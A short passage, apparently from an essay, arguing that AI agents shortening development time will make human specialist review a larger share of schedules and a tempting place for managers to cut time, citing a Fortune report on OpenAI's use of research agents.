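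AI itself may increase the pressure on the remaining human checks. Fortune reports that OpenAI now gets more than three days' worth of research from AI agents for each day its human staff work. Suppose a product used to take twelve weeks to develop and specialists took three more to review it, a fifth of the schedule. If agents cut development to four weeks and the specialists still need three, the review takes up more than two fifths. Managers who want an earlier launch will then see the review as the most obvious place to save time.
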